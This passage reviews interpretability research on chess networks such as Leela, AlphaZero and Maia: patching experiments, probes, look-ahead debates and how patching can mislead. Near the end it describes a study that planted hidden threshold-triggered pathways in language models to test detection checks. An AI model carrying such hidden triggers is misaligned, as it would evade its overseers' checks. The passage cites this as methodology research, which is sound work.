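In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz sorted the puzzles more finely by giving each new target square the next number. In set 112, the first two moves land on one square and the 3rd move on another, as in the knight sacrifice. The results again concern only the chosen move:

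| Set | Where the three moves land | Heads with the strongest patching effects | Effect of patching the 3rd move's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | All on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 | Same square as the 1st move's target |
| 112 | The first two on one square, the 3rd on another | L12H12, with 0.73 | Strongest |
| 122 | The last two on one square, the 1st on another | None strong | Weakest |
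| 123 | All on different squares | None strong | In between |

L12H12's effect of 0.73 in set 112 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 33%. Its effect is smaller in the other sets. Its average over all the puzzles is fairly high mainly because sacrifices and captures on the same square are so common.

A head's average effect depends on the mix of puzzles. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.5 when the first two targets coincide and 0.1 when they differ. The first group makes up 83% of the puzzles, so the average is 0.43. In the unfiltered Lichess puzzles, only 47% are in that group, so the average would be 0.29. The head would look a third less important, although it worked in the same way. In ordinary positions, where sacrifices are even rarer, its average effect might be too small to notice.

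The value results are averages over the same mixture, so L12H12's effect of 0.49 on the win log odds is probably more representative of evaluations that depend on a sacrifice than of evaluations in general.

How much a head matters also depends on whether the puzzle ends in mate. Cruz found that zeroing L12H12's weight between the 3rd and 1st moves' targets does more damage in mating puzzles than in others, even within set 112. Another head, L12H17, does something similar in some five-move puzzles but matters more when there is no mate. A study of Leela's evaluation that mixed mating attacks with wins of material might therefore find that both heads are moderately important and miss that each matters more in a different type of position.

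### Moves further ahead

Cruz also looked for effects of the player's later moves. Patching the 5th move's target lowers the log odds of the 1st move in most sets of five-move puzzles. The effect is strong in set 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233.

The last three moves seem to explain much of this. In set 11223, the 3rd and 4th moves land on one square and the 5th on another, the same pattern as the first three moves in set 112. In set 11233, the 4th and 5th moves share a square, as the 2nd and 3rd do in set 122, where patching the 3rd move's target also has the weakest effect. Leela may therefore use the same mechanism at different points in a line. L12H12 fits this idea, since in set 11223 it carries information from the 5th move's target to the 1st move's target.

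In sets 12334 and 12344, L12H12 doesn't behave as the rule predicts. Some of the sets are small, because Cruz included any with more than 50 puzzles.

For the 7th move, Cruz used a separate collection of 2,200 puzzles with looser filters, because long puzzles are scarce. Patching the move's target square has a small effect in most sets, and a probe finds that square only a little more accurately than a probe on a random network. The 7th move seems to be near the limit of how far ahead Leela computes in one run.

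The opponent's 2nd and 4th moves have no clear effect of their own in any set, although probes can find their target squares with high accuracy. Leela may use this information indirectly, or a patch on one square may not capture it. The experiment would be worth repeating with the value output, because an opponent's good defence might matter more for estimating who will win than for choosing the 1st move.

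Cruz observes that the effect of the remaining squares suddenly rises in the last layer, but this probably applies only to the chosen move, not to the evaluation. The rise usually comes from the target square of the move that Leela prefers in the corrupted position. Patching that square raises that move's score, which lowers the correct move's probability because the probabilities of all moves add up to one. The value head doesn't compare moves in this way, so a map of the evaluation shouldn't show a rise for this reason.

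### Does Leela look ahead or recognise patterns?

Jenner and colleagues conclude that Leela looks ahead, meaning that it represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. A commenter on the blog post argued that patching can't show this, even in principle, because Leela might instead have learned patterns that span several moves.

For instance, a knight move to g6 is often strong when the black king is on h8 with no way out to g8 and a white rook can reach the h-file. During training, Leela could gradually learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can retreat to h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. A network with this pattern would also need to know whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would worsen its choice of move. The commenter would call it look-ahead only if Leela went through the moves and assessed the final position, which would let it solve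 combinations unlike any it had seen in training.

The objection is compatible with the patching results. A large effect on h4 means later layers use information stored at that square, but it doesn't show what procedure put the information there.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A mechanism might recognise one particular mate with a rook on h4, all rook mates on the h-file, rook mates anywhere on the board, or even a rook trapping a queen. The more cases it covers, the more it resembles a general algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, partly because the same attention heads seem to help in a broad range of positions.

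Cruz's results partly support both sides. L12H12 matters mostly when the moves land in one particular arrangement, which looks like a specialised pattern. But the head also responds when that arrangement comes two moves later in the line, which a collection of memorised positions wouldn't obviously do.

Search would require comparing several lines, and the paper claims only that Leela looks ahead along one. Cruz tested whether Leela also compares lines, using puzzles in which it has two leading candidates for the first move, each with its own continuation. Patching the target square of the 3rd move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line.

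This suggests that Leela represents both continuations at once. It isn't strong evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities must add up to one. A patch that makes the first line less attractive therefore raises the probability of the second, even if Leela evaluates the two separately. The sets were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each. Lin and colleagues also report "parallel reasoning behavior" in Leela and note that it fits the design of the policy head.

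### What the win estimate adds to the dispute

The commenter later tested the idea with Leela's value output. If Leela finds the first move of a mate because it has detected the mate, its win estimate should also be high. The estimate might stay moderate if Leela has only recognised a promising kind of move.

The test used composed chess problems, which differ from positions in normal games and often have surprising solutions. Of 54,424 valid problems, 1,895 had only one winning move, and 1,274 of these were forced mates in fewer than ten moves by White. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half the puzzles, but its average win probability was about 40% in the mates it solved and about 30% in those it failed. This probability didn't fall as the mates became longer, and Leela solved the longer ones more often.

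Material seemed to matter much more. When White was far behind in material, Leela's average win probability dropped to about zero, even in problems where it chose the winning move. This is only a correlation, since the problems differ in many other ways, but it suggests that the value output can fail to reflect a tactic even when the move output is correct. Similarly, in one puzzle that Leela fails, Sandmann and colleagues found a win probability of 20% before the correct move and 99.5% after it.

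The commenter concluded that Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition, but accepted that look-ahead might sometimes contribute. Jenner suspected that many of the composed problems were too hard for Leela. It could get the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural, without calculating why it won. This is less likely for the puzzles in the paper, because a weak network that also favors natural-looking moves gives the right ones little probability. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

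The value-head appendix supports Jenner's point about selection. If small changes to the board lower the win log odds by several units on average, Leela's evaluation in those puzzles depends on details that decide whether the tactic works. In the composed problems, the win estimate often doesn't seem to reflect the solution at all, so patching them might mostly show the effects of material and other general features.

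Jenner predicted that the paper's experiments would produce smaller effects on the composed problems. For the evaluation, the most informative test of this would compare problems where Leela picks the right move and rates the position as winning with problems where it picks the right move but rates the position as losing. If the 3rd move's target square affects the chosen move in both groups but the win estimate only in the first, then a tactic can influence Leela's move without influencing its evaluation.

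## Material, threats and king safety taken separately

No published study appears to have built separate pairs of positions for material, threats and king safety, patched activations within each pair and measured Leela's value output. Four lines of research come closest. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for all three concepts and compared them with AlphaZero's evaluation. Lin and colleagues altered individual features inside Leela, Litman edited positions and switched off attention heads in Maia-3, and Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela away from safe moves.

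| Network | Output | Intervention | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Value | None | Material, threats, king safety |
| Leela, BT4 | Moves | Removing a pawn; ablating, copying and steering features | Material, threats |
| Maia-3 | Moves | Removing or relocating pieces; ablating heads | Threats |
| Leela, T82 | Moves; value only in the positions after a move | Steering; patching squares; ablating one attention weight | Threats, king safety |

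### Decoding the concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess network has 20 convolutional blocks, and its value head outputs one number from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the activations after each block to predict scores that an older engine, Stockfish 8, computes with hand-written formulas. The scores include material, threats and king safety, each calculated as one side's total minus the other's.

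In the trained network, the probes for most concepts improve over the first blocks and level off after about the tenth. But the probes for Stockfish's material and threat scores do best in an early block and become much worse in later ones. In a longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues give two possible reasons. The network may use this information in further calculations and then discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

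More specific concepts behave differently. A simpler measure of material difference, which only counts pieces, becomes easier to decode with depth. Probes accurately detect whether the player can capture the enemy queen, and their accuracy on whether the opponent threatens mate in one move rises throughout the network, so threats don't have a single depth. McGrath and colleagues don't discuss the depth of king safety separately, so the best guide is the usual levelling off after the tenth block.

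These depths probably don't apply to Leela, because detecting a bishop's attack along a long diagonal takes several convolutional blocks in AlphaZero but only one attention layer in Leela.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output, v, from the concept scores:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a concept score, each w is its fitted weight and b is a constant. Material was among the first concepts to gain weight during training. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) gained substantial weight only later. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik noticed a similar order in games between successive versions of the network. An early version learned to judge material, and the next improved mainly in king safety.

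When the formula included only differences in piece counts, the weights were close to the textbook piece values. Tang and colleagues cite a similar analysis of AlphaZero that put a queen at 9.5 pawns, while their own method of removing pieces gave only 5.14 with Stockfish. The tanh may explain part of the gap, because it flattens near −1 and 1, so the weights inside it can keep growing after the evaluation has almost stopped changing. The inverse of tanh is half the log odds of the expected score, so a study of material in Leela could get a similar benefit by measuring log odds.

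The piece removed to make a material pair should also not be in the middle of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe of AlphaZero's network was furthest off in predicting Stockfish's total score. In all 12 where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often as part of an exchange. AlphaZero's network seems to take the coming capture into account. If Leela does the same, removing a queen that is about to be captured might hardly change the evaluation.

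### Why decoding doesn't settle use

The fitted weights, like probes, show only correlations. A side with a safe king often has other advantages that the formula leaves out, so the weight on king safety may partly reflect them.

Changing the board doesn't always separate one concept from others. The preprint gives the example of a queen that shields its own king from an enemy piece. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so removing the threat to the queen also changes the king's safety. McGrath and colleagues considered changing the activations directly, but warned that this might push the network into states it never normally reaches. Patching reduces that risk by using activations from a real position, but it doesn't solve the problem of the pinned queen, because researchers still have to construct a suitable second position.

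Research on Maia-2, an earlier model that imitates human players, shows that probes can accurately decode concepts from a model even when it makes little use of them. Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as an input, so the same weights can play like a beginner or a strong amateur. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, including threats to particular pieces and king safety. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and for a typical concept the accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings.

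At the lowest ratings, Maia-2 chose the best move in 14.4% of the test positions. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only its final layer, which turns activations into moves, the figure rose to 82.8%. The activations already contained enough information to find most of the best moves, but the original final layer barely used it. Likewise, a probe could decode king safety almost perfectly from Leela's activations even if the value head didn't use that information.

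### Removing a pawn and removing its feature

Lin and colleagues compared a change to the board with a change inside BT4. They had decomposed each attention and feed-forward layer into 16,384 features, with 30 active on any one square. To change a feature, they adjust the square's token:

h̃ = h + α·a·w

Here h is the token, a is the feature's strength on that square and w is the direction in which the feature writes. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution.

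In the main example, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing the h7 pawn, with support from a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move, Qxh7+, only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

Lin and colleagues first removed White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate. They then restored the pawn and ablated a first-layer feature on g2 that marks the player's own pawns. The table gives each move's probability, with its raw score in brackets:

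| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Without the pawn feature on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (mate) | 28.8% (2.04) | 91.7% (3.59) | 90.6% (3.53) |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% (2.26) | 0.26% (−2.29) | 1.20% (−0.79) |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% (1.95) | 0.61% (−1.42) | 0.28% (−2.24) |

Removing the pawn raises the log odds of Qxh7+ by 3.3, and removing only the feature raises them by 3.2, about 96% of the full effect. Some of this agreement is expected, because the feature is on the pawn's square and very close to the input. But BT4 gives every square a summary of the whole board before the first layer, and the first attention layer can spread information about the pawn to more squares. The close match suggests that the information about the pawn on other squares matters little in this position.

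The probability of the mate, Qxh7+, rises largely because the raw scores of the other moves fall. The score of Qxh7+ increases by 1.55, while that of fxg7+ falls by 4.55. Even if the score of Qxh7+ had stayed at 2.04, its probability would have risen to about 70%.

The reason for the pawn's effect is less clear. The pawn on g2 protects White's queen on h3, and Lin and colleagues suggest that BT4 overvalues this kind of protection. Ablating the pawn feature weakens a later feature on h3, associated with exchanging queens, by 37%. But steering that later feature directly, with α = −2, raised the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with 63 for removing the pawn. It also raised the probability of Qxd7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn nearly eliminates that move. The queen-exchange feature can therefore explain only a small part of the pawn's effect.

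A second proposed link involves a feature for threats of check from an enemy rook or queen. It is active on g2 when the pawn is there and on g7 when the pawn feature is gone. Copying its strength from g2 to g7 lowered fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58%, again a much smaller change than the full effect.

The position is also a poor test of how Leela evaluates material. Removing the pawn takes away one point of material, the queen's protection and possibly some of the king's shelter. White can mate in one move with or without the pawn, so a perfect evaluation would give White a certain win in both positions. If BT4's estimates are already close to that, removing the pawn changes the best move but barely changes the evaluation, which leaves almost no difference for patching to trace.

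### Attack and defence of one square

Lin and colleagues used the same position to test how BT4 represents threats. Black's rook on f7 would defend the h7 pawn if Black's knight on g7 were not in the way. One first-layer feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. They copied its strength from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off.

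Here the copied activation comes from another square in the same run. This changes less than moving the knight off g7, which would open the rook's line but also remove the target of fxg7+. But the network now has a false signal that the rook defends h7 alongside accurate signals that a knight blocks the rook, which no real position would produce.

The second test concerns the bishop on d3, which supports the queen's capture. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control of h7. Setting the attention between d3 and h7 to zero in all three lowered Qxh7+ only to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution (α = −2) lowered it to 0.7%.

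Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to duplication. The three features write in very similar directions, so information from one layer can partly replace what is missing from another, and the stronger intervention cancels the copies too. That is plausible, but α = −2 reverses the sign of a feature's contribution at full strength instead of just removing it, and this reversed contribution may never occur in normal play.

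Lin and colleagues found that an individual feature's effect is usually close to proportional to α when α is between −2 and 2. If this also holds for the three bishop features together, removing them with α = −1 would lower the mate's probability to about 15%. To avoid having to choose α, the researcher could use a patch instead, moving the bishop off the diagonal, running BT4 on the new position and copying only the three features' strengths on h7 into the original run.

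### How widely BT4 spreads its evaluation

As information about a move passes through BT4, it becomes concentrated on the squares where the move starts and lands. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the features' total effect on the top move comes from these two squares. Over 1,000 positions, this share rose through the layers and was close to 1 in the last, as expected from the design of the policy head.

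The features also differ from move to move. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two most likely moves. On average, only 7% of the features on either list were on both. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, the figure was below 2%. An experiment on one move may therefore reveal little about features that affect the evaluation of the whole position.

The last layer's value features have the opposite layout, since they can be active on all 64 squares. In a random sample, 89.9% of the high-value feature's activations came from positions with a predicted value above 0.8, but the feature was active in only 41.6% of the cases that met this condition. For the low-value feature, the corresponding figures were 83.1% and 77.7%. Other features must carry part of the evaluation, particularly in winning positions.

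Suppose two positions differ by 3 in the log odds of winning, and all 64 squares contribute equally in the last layer. Patching one square there would change the log odds by about 0.05, enough to lower a win probability of 90% to 89.6%. If the same information were on one square in an earlier layer, patching that square would produce the full change of 3. Patching effects that fade towards the last layer may therefore mean that the information has spread across the board, rather than that later layers have stopped using it.

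Patching random sets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 squares would help distinguish these cases. If every square holds a copy of the evaluation, the effect should grow with the number of squares patched, though only roughly in proportion because the value head is a small nonlinear network. If a few squares carry most of the evaluation, the effect should jump when a set includes one of them.

Lin and colleagues identified the value features by when they are active and did not test their effect on the value output. A researcher could test this by copying the strengths of both features on all 64 squares from one position to another and measuring how far the evaluation moves toward that of the first position. Even a large effect would only show where BT4 represents its overall evaluation. Material, threats and king safety have presumably been combined by that point in the network, so separating them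 requires patches in earlier layers.

### Knight forks in Maia-3

Litman's work on Maia-3 separates the parts of a threat more carefully than any study of Leela. Litman began with 500 positions from human games in which a knight can fork the king and queen, ran the smallest version of Maia-3 on them, and read the fork's score at each depth. In 92% of the positions, the score first crossed a fixed threshold right after the attention step in layer 5.

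The fork might cross there simply because Maia-3 settles on its best move at that point. Litman therefore tested the second-best move in the same positions, and repeated the measurement after deleting the queen, moving the king or doing both:

| Move | First crosses the threshold at layer 5's attention step |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | 92% |
| Same move, attacking only the king | 70% |
| Same move, attacking only the queen | 32% |
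| Same move, attacking neither | 6% |
| Second-best move in the original position | 18% |

The check accounts for more of the pattern than the attack on the queen. The layer 5 result also does not simply reflect which move is best. With the queen removed, the knight's check was still Maia-3's first choice in only 34% of the positions, but about 70% of the checks crossed the threshold at that layer.

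Litman then ablated the attention heads one at a time in 100 positions. Without head 5 of layer 5, the fork's score fell by 2.94 on average, and the fork was no longer the top move in 62 positions. The other heads tested changed the score by at most 0.14. Later tests with pawn forks showed that this head deals with knight moves and not with forks in general.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* repeats the ablations on a larger version of Maia-3, with 23 million parameters and 128 heads. Like Maia-2, Maia-3 takes ratings as an input, and Litman varied them from 700 to 2500. Head L2H8 contributes about 0.5 to 0.75 to a fork's score at every rating, whichever piece gives the fork. Heads L5H2 and L7H12 become four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rises, and at 2500 they account for 30% of the total effect of all heads.

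Litman calculated the average layer of the heads, weighting each head by the size of its effect. Between the lowest and highest ratings, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

Part of this shift isn't specific to forks. In the same positions, the average depth increased by 0.29 layers for Maia-3's best alternative to the knight fork and by 0.32 for a move that loses a piece. Both moves became less likely as the rating rose, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the shift. The depth at which a fork reaches 75% of its final score, a separate measure that doesn't use ablation, also increased.

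Two versions of the same model rely on different heads, so there is no reason to expect L5H2 to have the same function in Leela. The controls are easier to apply to Leela. Ablating a head removes information about both the queen and the check, but patching from the position without the queen into the one with the fork would replace the information about the queen and keep most of the information about the check.

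Maia-3 also estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss, so the same experiments could measure its evaluation. The results might be quite different, because a head that only raises the scores of good knight moves could strongly affect the chosen move without changing the win estimate. A head that detects the loose queen should affect both.

### The shift towards safe moves

The closest evidence on king safety in Leela comes from the moves that different layers of T82 prefer. Sandmann and colleagues read these preferences by switching off all later layers, as they did for the knight sacrifice. They then measured how the preferred moves would affect a concept score from Stockfish 8, such as the safety of the player's own king:

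preference = Σ π(m) · [c(after move m) − c(before)]

π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the concept score. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to a move that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 14 − 3 = 11 centipawns.

Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift usually improves play. In a tournament between the layers, Leela's rating rose from 1117 after layer 11 to 2268 for the full network, though the later layers also change much else.

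The measure describes which moves a layer favours, not what the layer represents. A layer could favour castling because it is common in Leela's training games, without computing how exposed the king is. Stockfish calculates the king-safety score from the board, so Leela may not contain an equivalent quantity.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then forgets

The preference for safety sometimes seems to override a winning move. Sandmann and colleagues used the Jenner group's filters to find puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the full network gets wrong. They required the full network to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one.

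Sandmann and colleagues first checked whether Leela had failed to look ahead. They repeated the square patches on the forgotten puzzles, measuring the log odds of the correct move even though Leela no longer chose it. Patching the 3rd move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though the effect diminished after layer 11. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability.

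In the puzzles Leela failed to solve, the attention weight in L12H12 that connects the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's also still mattered. Setting it to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these puzzles. In 61.6% of them, zeroing this weight had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Leela therefore seems to compute much of the solution before choosing a different move.

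In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, and the final feed-forward layer then overrides it.

To test whether a preference for safety is responsible, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network. For each concept, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the full network's preference for that concept, averaged over ordinary positions. They then pushed the activations along or against this direction. Reducing the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, recovering 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Reducing the emphasis on the player's own king safety also helped, but less, so the 71.7% figure concerns threats more directly than king safety.

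With the same intervention, Leela solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less, which is good evidence that this direction affects the choice between safe and aggressive moves.

The intervention's result is weaker evidence that Leela had found each solution and then suppressed it, because the intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Tactical puzzles tend to reward checks, captures and sacrifices, so making Leela more aggressive should help even where it had not found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the preference for safety.

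The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause either. The policy head is trained to match the moves that Leela's search prefers, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Such positions are probably rare in training, so Leela may be applying a heuristic that works well in more typical games.

### What the value head does in forgotten puzzles

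In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher win estimate after the correct move than after the alternative. This result compares two separate runs, one after each move, without patching. The higher estimate therefore appears once the sacrifice is on the board, when there is one move fewer to look ahead. The estimate for the original position could still be too low, as in the puzzle where it rose from 20% to 99.5% after the correct move. The 97.0% also counts small differences the same as large ones.

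The late shift towards safety might affect only the choice of move, or it might also make Leela underestimate its winning chances. Either is possible because the final feed-forward layer changes the tokens that the policy and value heads both take as input. Running the value head on the original position with and without that layer would show whether the win estimate falls at the same layer as the correct move's probability.

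Recording the value output during steering would be a second test. If the win estimate rises in puzzles that Leela solves only with steering, but stays the same in quiet positions, the preference for safety probably also lowers Leela's evaluation of the tactic. If the estimate rises everywhere, steering may simply bias Leela's evaluation upward.

Neither test would isolate king safety, because a winning sacrifice also changes the material and creates threats. To isolate it, researchers would need the pairs with and without a pawn in front of the king. They would also need to track the king's square separately, which the patching experiments on T82 grouped with the other squares.

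## How patching can mislead, and the checks that catch it

A patch can change the evaluation a great deal for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested, and patching a square that matters can leave the evaluation almost unchanged. A study of pins in another chess network shows how convincing the evidence can look before researchers add the right controls.

### The pin study

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* looks for absolute pins (pins against the king) in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. The network estimates a position's value by choosing one of many narrow ranges, or "buckets".

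The researchers first trained a linear probe to detect pins from the network's activations. It did much better than three baselines: one that used the raw piece positions, to test how easily a probe can find pins from the board alone, one that used an untrained network, and one that used random labels.

They then applied a mean-difference patch along the pin direction. Such a patch usually takes the average activations in positions with the concept, subtracts the average in positions without it, and adds the difference to a new position's activations. The pin patch changed the value predictions considerably. Together, the two results look like good evidence that the network represents pins and uses them to evaluate positions.

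Two controls weaken that conclusion. The researchers repeated the patch with a placebo direction, which represents whether a king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen are on the same line, a broader concept than a pin. A shift along this direction changed the value output more than a shift of the same size along the pin direction.

The two directions are nearly at right angles, so the placebo's effect can't come from pin information it happens to contain. If the cosine between them were 0.1, a shift of ten units along the placebo direction would move the activations by only one unit along the pin direction. The network may still use pins, but a large effect on the value output is not specific to them. Comparing with random directions is a weaker test, because most random directions probably have little effect on the later layers.

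In the other control, the researchers scored each legal move. The network's recommended move rarely changed, although the predicted bucket changed much more often. Counting bucket changes can exaggerate an effect. If buckets were one percentage point wide, a shift from 62.9% to 63.1% would count as a change. In a study of Leela's evaluation, a patch hasn't failed just because the best move stays the same, but researchers should measure how far the evaluation moves, not just whether it crosses a bucket boundary.

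Probe accuracy and the effect of patching also peaked at different layers, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters, so the layer where a concept is easiest to decode is a poor guide to where changing it has the most effect.

### Patching a direction and patching a token

The pin study changed activations along a direction, while most patching on Leela copies a whole token from a second position. If h is a token in the original run and h′ the same token in the other run, three common interventions are:

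- whole-token patch: h̃ = h′
- patch along a direction: h̃ = h + [v·(h′ − h)]v
- mean-difference patch: h̃ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here v is a direction of length one, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, and α sets the strength.

A whole-token patch transfers everything that differs between the two runs on that square, so it needs a well-chosen pair but no theory of how Leela encodes the concept. Patching along v transfers a single number and depends on v being the right direction. A mean-difference patch uses an average over many positions rather than one particular second position. If pins are more common in positions with queens on the board, the average difference will also include some information about queens.

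### Copies on other squares

Suppose the tokens for the squares of a knight, its king and an enemy bishop each record that the bishop pins the knight. Patching only one of these tokens may hardly change Leela's evaluation, because the other two still record the pin. This is the OR case from the noising examples, and the obvious remedy is to patch all three tokens together.

Copies can also come from different layers, as BT4's three features for the bishop's control of h7 do. Patching the whole token after the last of these layers replaces every copy, while patching one head replaces only that head's contribution.

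According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), BT4's value head averages the final tokens of all 64 squares. Replacing one token after the last layer therefore changes that average by only 1/64 of the difference between the original and replacement tokens, however important the concept is to the evaluation.

Researchers can't predict the effect of patching a group of components by adding up the effects of patching each one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested this on GPT-2 small with the sentences about John and Mary. Patching all 144 attention heads reduced the right name's lead by 3.68 on average, less than patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit did.

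Single patches also can't show whether one component's effect depends on another. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A lets B respond as usual, and patching B leaves A unchanged. No run combines a changed A with an output from B that doesn't match it, so any prediction about such combinations would fit the data.

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much single patches leave untested. They consider theories that express the output as a cubic polynomial in the components' activations, where each component responds linearly to earlier ones. Single patches leave 30% of this family's dimensions untested when there are two components, and 71% when there are five.

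Their remedy is to force B's output to each of two values, once with A unchanged and once with A patched. For Leela, A could be L12H12 and B could be L14H3, the head in the last layer with the largest effect on the win estimate. If a prime marks an output from the corrupted run, then

interaction = [V(A′, B′) − V(A′, B)] − [V(A, B′) − V(A, B)]

A result near zero means L14H3's effect on the evaluation V is about the same whether or not L12H12 has changed. The interaction can be small. Kadu and colleagues found that patching the earlier of two connected heads in GPT-2 small changed the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

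### Later layers that compensate

When a patch removes a signal, a later head that normally does little may start supplying it, which researchers call self-repair. For instance, one head might send the value head a signal that Black's king is exposed. If a patch removes that signal, a later head might detect the exposed king from other squares and send a similar one. The first head would then look unimportant, although Leela normally relies on it.

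Leela's normalisations could compensate for a patch in a simpler way. If the patch shortens a token's vector, the next normalisation scales up everything left in it.

Comparing noising with denoising can reveal the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two effects differ by exactly one term, the interaction between the patched component and the rest of the network:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

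In a made-up example, the win log odds are 2.0 in the clean position and 0 in the corrupted one. Noising a head lowers them to 1.8, but denoising it raises them to 1.5. The interaction is 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3, so if the researcher uses only noising, the rest of the network hides most of the head's effect.

Noising also gives low scores to GPT-2's "backup" heads, which copy the right name when the main heads fail, because their interaction terms are negative. Denoising misses the heads that detect repeated names, scoring them near zero, because these heads matter only when others are active too.

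A negative interaction can come from self-repair or from copies that already exist. A researcher can distinguish the two with path patching, which holds the later layers at their clean outputs. If the log odds fall by 1.5 instead of 0.2, the later layers were compensating. A small fall is harder to interpret, because freezing the later layers also blocks any normal route through them.

Minimal pairs reduce the problem. The size of the interaction is at most

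‖change in the component‖ × ‖change in everything that bypasses it‖ × maximum curvature

where the curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line. Two similar inputs keep both changes small. When the inputs to GPT-2 small differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the researchers replaced the names in the John and Mary sentences with three unrelated ones, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

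A one-piece edit in chess isn't always a small change in this sense. Adding the pawn on h6 that blocks a checkmate may alter many of Leela's activations considerably.

### Activations that no position produces

Suppose Black's king is on g8 behind a pawn on g7, and the corrupted position lacks the pawn. Patching in only the g8 token from the corrupted position gives Leela a king token that reflects an open file and a g7 token that still encodes a pawn, a combination that no real board produces.

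Patching only part of a token's activation can push that token outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a disc of radius r that contains all the normal activations. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 41% farther from the centre than the edge is.

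Such activations are harmless if the later layers ignore what is unusual about them. But they can also switch on a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which one unit computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

This unit is zero for all four normal inputs: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) in class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) in class B. The class A mean minus the class B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5. The network then assigns the input to class A, as the researcher intended, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising normal class A inputs.

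A patch can also seem harmless in the positions a researcher tests but change the output in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing patches in varied contexts. For Leela, that would mean testing them in endgames as well as middlegames.

One check on a patch is to measure how far the patched activation lies from normal ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this check by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Each planted unit switches on only when its input exceeds a threshold set just above the highest value on any of their prompts. The models' normal answers stayed the same, but some patches switched the new units on. By switching the units off, they identified the patches that gave the right answer only because of those units.

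The usual distance measures failed to identify these misleading patches, which were often closer to normal activations than the sound patches were. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two common measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, and never above 0.62 on any task.

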